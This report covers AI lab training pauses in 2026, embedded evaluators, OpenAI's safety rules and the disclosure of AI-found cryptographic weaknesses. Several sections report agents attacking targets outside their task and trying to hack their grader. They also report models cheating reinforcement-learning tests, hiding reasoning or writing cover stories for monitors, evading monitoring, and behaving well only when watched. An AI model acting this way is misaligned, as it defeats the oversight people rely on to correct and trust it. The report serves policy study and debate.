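*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. The models involved had been running without their normal cyber safeguards for a test, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave its pretraining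 researchers similar tasks. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

Gizmodo reported that Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and gave no date for resuming them. Anthropic restarted its internal tests after a short break. The suspension removed one way for a test to go wrong, but it left Anthropic as the main judge of these models' hacking abilities.

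Anthropic had been more confident in public. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31. That pause had lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before Anthropic made the argument.

### Amodei's September essay

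On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which Amodei thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

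Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

His plan had three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own staff have. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

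Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for one. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he argued that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

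### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period and can also examine how it trains models, whether it keeps its safety commitments, and how it handles incidents. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside bank employees.

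A person with an employee's access can help check a promise to delay, because they can see whether a large training run has started. Someone who receives only a finished model can't tell when the company began training it. By November, according to Johnson, METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were working inside Anthropic on these terms. OpenAI has also invited in METR, along with three other organisations.

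Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation, took this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Embedded evaluators partly solve that problem because they can look for what the company left out.

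Evaluators have less power than a bank supervisor, who can call on a regulator to punish the bank. Amodei gives them the job of verifying, assessing and reporting, but not the power to stop a release. They also depend on the company's continued cooperation unless a law guarantees their access, which his November essay proposes.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on debates inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told her that the labs had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the labs could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain.

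The sources blamed two problems. One comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A model that passes by cheating gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training reinforces cheating too. More capable models find more ways to cheat, including ways around safety guardrails.

The other problem is monitoring. Labs have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that a person or another AI system can spot a dangerous plan. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

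All of this comes from anonymous sources. Mills doesn't say how many employees hold the gloomiest view, and some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems. But public evidence supports parts of the account. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged in August that his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

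People inside and outside the labs were debating whether the labs should keep future frontier models for internal use, stop training new models, or let outsiders benefit through limited products in fields such as science, mathematics and office work.

Using a model only internally would keep it away from criminals unless someone stole it, but staff would still be running a model they might not control. Limited products would spread the benefits more widely. A lab could let a mathematician submit a conjecture and receive a computer-checked proof, without letting them give the model any other task. This works well where the lab can check the answer automatically. A safe product for general office work would be much harder to design, because that work involves open-ended requests and other companies' systems. Only halting training would avoid creating a more dangerous model, but it would also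 give up whatever good that model might have done.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and that the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### What could delay an OpenAI launch

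OpenAI published its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. They divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards at each stage.

During research, OpenAI trains models in sandboxes, isolated environments with no internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work. Staff can also order a stop, and research systems must then cut off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Before and during internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For outside customers, it adds protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

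The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second limit. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, people might take an hour to spot and confirm a problem, and by then it makes little difference whether the machines stop in 35 seconds or five minutes. An automatic stop removes that hour, but only for the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI has set the system to detect. METR reported in October that its review had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

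Incomplete safety documentation during training could also delay a launch. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. Such a rule would hold up training until the documentation was complete, even if nobody had found a fault in the model. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

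On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive capability threshold.

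OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other tests, to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, its perplexity is 1/*p*, so a one-in-ten chance gives a perplexity of 10.

This measure is convenient because a lab can calculate it exactly and a model can't easily do badly on purpose. But it mostly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, and the employees who spoke to Axios were worried about reinforcement learning in particular. The other tests would have to detect those gains.

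*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but that the company did not set the first threshold or specify the evidence a lab would need to pass. Downes dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh for an opening proposal, but it will be fair if OpenAI never supplies these details.

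### When a safeguard is enough, and when only waiting helps

A lab that finds a dangerous fault can release the model with an extra safeguard or wait. The choice depends largely on whether the lab can measure the fault, whether it can test a fix before release, and whether the model is just as dangerous when only the lab's staff use it.

| Fault | Can the lab measure it? | Can it test a fix before release? | Is internal use just as dangerous? | Sensible response |
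|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known jailbreak gets past the classifiers | Yes | Yes | No, unless an employee wants to misuse the model | Add a safeguard and release |
| The classifiers miss too many new kinds of attack | Partly, through red-teaming | Partly | No, with the same exception | Delay general release, but allow trusted access |
| An agent can get out of its test environment | Yes, once someone discovers the route | Yes | Yes | Stop the tests until staff have closed the route |
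| A thief could steal the weights | Only roughly, through simulated break-ins | Only roughly | Yes | Secure the system before training the model |
| The model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching | Poorly | Poorly | Yes | Wait, and restrict internal use too |

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was the easiest kind to handle because Anthropic knew the technique and could measure how well a new classifier blocked it. A longer delay would have added little protection against that technique.

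Anthropic's pause in November is closer to the second row. Anthropic can't list every attack that customers will try, but it can hire red-teamers and count how many succeed. The danger comes mainly from having many customers, some of them malicious, so it makes sense to delay general release while staff keep using the model. The delay helps only because it gives Anthropic time to build better classifiers, so there is no reason to extend it once they pass the tests.

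A lab has to have weight security in place before it trains a model, because the trained weights are worth stealing whether or not the lab ever sells access. Delaying only the release would leave the weights on the same poorly protected computers, whereas delaying pretraining means the more dangerous model doesn't exist yet. This is the best argument for putting Anthropic's six-week delay before pretraining.

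Hidden misbehaviour is the hardest case because the tests for it may be misleading. Suppose a lab catches a model lying in 10% of its tests, retrains it and then catches it lying in 1%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Adding another monitor doesn't resolve this if the model has also learned to write reasoning that satisfies monitors. Until researchers can tell which happened, the lab has to limit its own use of the model too, because withholding it from customers protects only the customers.

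Anthropic took that approach with one model by limiting staff use of it. Amodei's proposed law would do the same across the industry by requiring a risk assessment each time a lab starts training a frontier model or deploying one internally. The US government's voluntary review covers only the weeks before a release.

Waiting solves none of these problems unless people use the time to work on them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

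### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs. If Anthropic really lost six weeks, it would give up 12% to 23% of a 6- to 12-month lead.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the effect of Anthropic delaying one training run. Lifland's median estimate was that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic did not delay the rest of its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and its existing models.

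If Lifland is right, the delay does Anthropic little harm but also does little to slow AI. It could still be worthwhile, because six more weeks of security work before a more capable model exists may well prevent a theft. That benefit depends on how well Anthropic uses the time and hardly at all on how much the delay slows the industry.

The trial waiting period may matter more. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 90 days and normally starts using it immediately to help develop the next one. With a 14-day wait, the lab can use each new model for research on only 76 of those 90 days, losing about 16% of the time. If progress speeds up and a better model arrives every 30 days, the lab loses about 47%. A fixed wait therefore restrains a lab most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

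Amodei wants the law to set a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Under the longest version in the 90-day example, a lab would always do its research with the previous generation of models. Lifland's estimates for both versions, given below, assume that labs follow the rule the whole time that AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
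|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, so the comparison between them is more useful than any single figure.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how a government should slow the labs down. Amodei is open to capping the computing power labs may use for AI research, but he prefers blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, because this rewards labs for making safer models. Johnson reports that Amodei would let the government's testing centre, CAISSI, decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland prefers the cap. He expects bitter disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because the science of measuring risk is still poor.

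Amodei's method creates better incentives than a cap if regulators can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. They can come fairly close when testing classifiers and jailbreaks, but they can't yet do it for a model that may be hiding its behaviour. A cap has the advantage that an inspector only needs to measure computing power.

### Who benefits from a model nobody else can use

Holding a model back can make its developer more powerful. The lab's staff can use it to write code, make discoveries and build the next model, while customers, governments and defenders have to use weaker models. This advantage is already valuable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

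Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman warned in September against losing control of powerful systems and against concentrating them in the hands of a few. These warnings are in tension because the easiest way to keep a dangerous model under control is to let very few people use it.

Embedded evaluators solve only part of the problem, because they let outsiders see what the lab is doing with its best models but not use them. Releasing limited products would share some of the benefits. Of Anthropic's measures, only the waiting period reduces the advantage a lab gets from keeping a model to itself, and it lasts two weeks in the trial version. If Anthropic withheld a model from the public for three months, its researchers could use it to improve later models for about eleven of those thirteen weeks.

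A longer internal wait would narrow that gap, as would a rule that a model too dangerous for customers could do only safety work inside the lab. Anthropic hasn't proposed such a rule. The rule would also have a drawback, since safety and capability researchers often use the same tools and it isn't always clear which kind of work an experiment belongs to.

### Whether the delay was publicity

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30 and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors don't usually welcome a delayed product, so the rise gave critics reason to suspect that the announcement was good advertising. But rumours of a research breakthrough at the company had spread over the weekend and may explain some of the rise.

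A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, Anthropic's announcement would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

Others replied that Anthropic had also moved many researchers away from building models, which is expensive, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The transfers are the better evidence, because Anthropic would not have needed them during a routine gap. A public company also takes a legal risk if it misleads shareholders about something this important. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter by disclosing whether Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November and whether any comparable run went ahead.

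### Developing faster while calling for delay

On November 5, less than four weeks before the announcement, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. Its estimate concerned tasks with a clear goal, and its researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

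A six-week delay is small compared with a change of that size. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still do as much work as it would in 92 weeks at the old pace, or almost 1.8 years. Since it delayed only one training run, the real figure would be higher.

Amodei could reply that the acceleration is his reason for wanting a slowdown, and that METR could measure it only because Anthropic gave outsiders access. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the company should keep working at twice its earlier speed. He justifies that by pointing to competition. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that a leading lab can influence others to adopt safer practices. He asks candidates who join Anthropic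 because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that this happens but doubts that it outweighs the harm, because Anthropic's effort to stay in front also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models sooner. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". Days before the stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

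The delays weaken one of Anthropic's arguments as well. In February it dropped its firmest promise to pause, arguing that a lab that stops alone only helps less careful ones. Nine months later it delayed a major training run and several launches without waiting for its competitors to do the same. OpenAI had done much the same in August. Both companies evidently think they can stop for a few weeks without falling too far behind, though neither case proves that a lab could do so for a year.

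## November and December 2026: deciding whether to publish dangerous findings in cryptography

A lab that doesn't release a model still has to decide what to do with the model's discoveries. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. Anthropic published one set of results in full on November 30. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography now in use, and would not publish the details.

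A lab has less control over a finding than over a model on its own servers. A mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, and nobody can take it back once others have read it.

### The lattice papers

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if they have never communicated before. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break the most common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

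ML-KEM and ML-DSA are two of the main post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in that many dimensions. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but might also help an attacker.

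Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The number of steps it takes grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the count only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. If an attack took 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* would square the count.

In practice those constants are enormous. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, and even they are far from practical. Stronger versions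 of the standards also add more parts while keeping *n* at 256, so they don't grow in the way that favours the new algorithm.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. It also found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, that would run on an ordinary computer. Some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

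CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, so it also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. The security firm Trail of Bits also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

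Publication was acceptable mainly because no reader could use the attack against a real system. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic said the work posed no real-world risk to today's security. CIRG welcomed the research and urged labs to report their failures too, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort the labs spent on each. A failed attack is useful evidence of a system's security only if people know how hard the attackers tried.

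Anthropic had made a similar choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

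The risk in publishing the lattice papers is that someone will improve the attack and keep the improvement secret. But the attack is still very far from practical, and publication lets the people who maintain the standards track progress toward a practical one.

### The weaknesses the labs would not describe

The government made the second set of findings public on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI,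 endorsed the government's guidance that night.

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two labs confirmed that they had made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

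The labs had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders can't check the labs' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly. The labs also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

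The two companies advised everyone to follow the NSA's steps and move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. They brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. This is the strongest evidence of concern in their statement, because the change is expensive and they know what the weaknesses are.

British officials had meanwhile confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in current use, and they too saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Their confirmation made it harder to dismiss the American warning as publicity for the labs, but it gave people who run computer systems no further detail to act on.

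### Why a flaw in a standard is harder to disclose

Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for the software flaws it found through Project Glasswing. In this process, the finder privately tells those who can fix a flaw, and they agree on when to tell the public. This works well for a web browser because its maker can write a fix and send it to every user.

When someone finds a flaw in a cryptographic standard, there is no single owner to tell. Thousands of companies build the same algorithm into browsers, bank cards, phones and industrial equipment, and a secret shared with all of them would soon leak. No one can patch the mathematics, so each company has to replace the algorithm, and a connection is safe only when the computers at both ends support the new one.

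Even fully replacing a vulnerable encryption method can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A medical record sent today may still be sensitive in 20 years, so an attack that becomes possible by then could still harm the patient.

Naming the affected algorithm can also help attackers, who can then set an AI model to search it for the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, but both found some within a few months, which suggests that other labs could too.

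An invented example shows how these considerations affect what a lab should reveal. The months count from the discovery.

| What the lab reveals | Defenders finish replacing the algorithm | Attackers have a working method | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 48 | Month 24 | 24 months |
| A general warning | Month 24 | Month 22 | 2 months |
| The name of the algorithm | Month 18 | Month 14 | 4 months |
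| The full method | Month 15 | Month 0 | 15 months |

Here the general warning is narrowly the best option. If knowing the algorithm's name let attackers find a method in month 17 instead of month 14, the exposure would fall to one month and naming the algorithm would be better. The choice depends on whether the name speeds up attackers more than defenders. The labs and the government can best estimate this, but outsiders can't check their estimate without learning the secret.

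### How people acted on a vague warning

The secrecy about which algorithms were weak began to fail within hours. On December 2, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. From the algorithms the NSA had told operators to look for, he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He considered RSA and a larger curve, P-384, possibly adequate as a stopgap. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if quantum computers had also greatly improved, and the NSA had mentioned no such improvement.

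Other experts reached different conclusions. Garrett (2026) pointed out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't mean it is insecure. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he later said only to follow the NSA's guidelines.

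Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was "broken". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that Schneier added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a system broken if it can be attacked faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would still take centuries. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warning and called the problem a strategic priority, not an emergency.

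If Valsorda is right, switching a hospital network from P-256 to P-384 might give the hospital time to plan a proper replacement, but if Prince's first warning was right, the switch might achieve nothing. An administrator who can't tell which is true may replace safe systems or leave weak ones in place. Attackers can read the same guesses, and trying a wrong one does them far less harm.

Soghoian, an independent security expert, worried that panic would lead organisations to rush. He compared the task to preparing for the Y2K bug without the years of planning and testing, and warned that hurried changes can take down important systems. He also noticed that NIST's statement seemed to cover only Anthropic's published lattice papers, so readers could easily assume its reassurance also applied to the secret findings.

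Official statements added to the confusion. The three agencies had denied an immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in its own notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements may be consistent, because the NSA was counting quantum computers as part of the threat and was addressing people whose information must stay secret for decades, but the NSA did not explain how they fit together.

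Investors reacted before anyone had explained the danger. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Its price fell to a two-year low after the NSA's warning (Constantin, 2026). Within hours, 50 bitcoins left each of four wallets that nobody had used for nearly 17 years and went to safer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs' joint statement as partly an attempt to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. On the day of the statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The labs had not disclosed whether the weakness affected the mathematics that bitcoin uses.

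The warning still did some good. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, which they might not have done if the labs and the government had stayed silent. The government could probably have helped smaller organisations more without describing the attack, for instance by saying clearly whether P-384 is an acceptable temporary replacement.

### The NSA's request to pause research

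The New York Times reported on December 3 that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google also agreed. Its two unnamed sources said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic published the lattice papers after that, so the request evidently did not prevent all publication.

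In their joint statement, the labs defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They wrote that they had stressed to the government "the need to move responsibly and quickly", and they cited an argument against slowing such research. The statement reads like an objection to the NSA's request, but it mentions neither a request nor a pause, and the labs never confirmed that there was a request. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the statement.

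The NSA is considering more lasting rules. It has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work, limiting how far commercial users can search for cryptographic weaknesses, and giving itself a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

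A first look would give the NSA time to warn defenders. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it would have a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the labs found them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. Clearances would also be a problem for the labs, which employ many foreign experts. A Reuters source said some cryptographers outside the United States could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

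The labs cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should sometimes delay disclosing a discovery while others assess it and prepare defences, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

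Soghoian agrees that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the delay equals about two thirds of the American lead. The pause probably set Anthropic back less than that, because its models kept improving during the pause and may work faster when the research resumes.

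The case for a pause is that each new attack is another secret to protect, because a thief who broke into a lab could steal a finished method instead of having to discover one. Once organisations have good reason to replace an algorithm, a second attack on it helps them little but could be very useful to a thief. A short pause would also give the labs time to secure their findings, much as the delays in training new models were meant to give them time to secure model weights.

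That case is much weaker for research on the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Companies are about to build them into systems they may use for decades, so a flaw found now would do far less damage than one found after the move. A narrower restriction could delay new attacks on algorithms that companies are already replacing, while letting labs and outside cryptographers keep testing the new standards.
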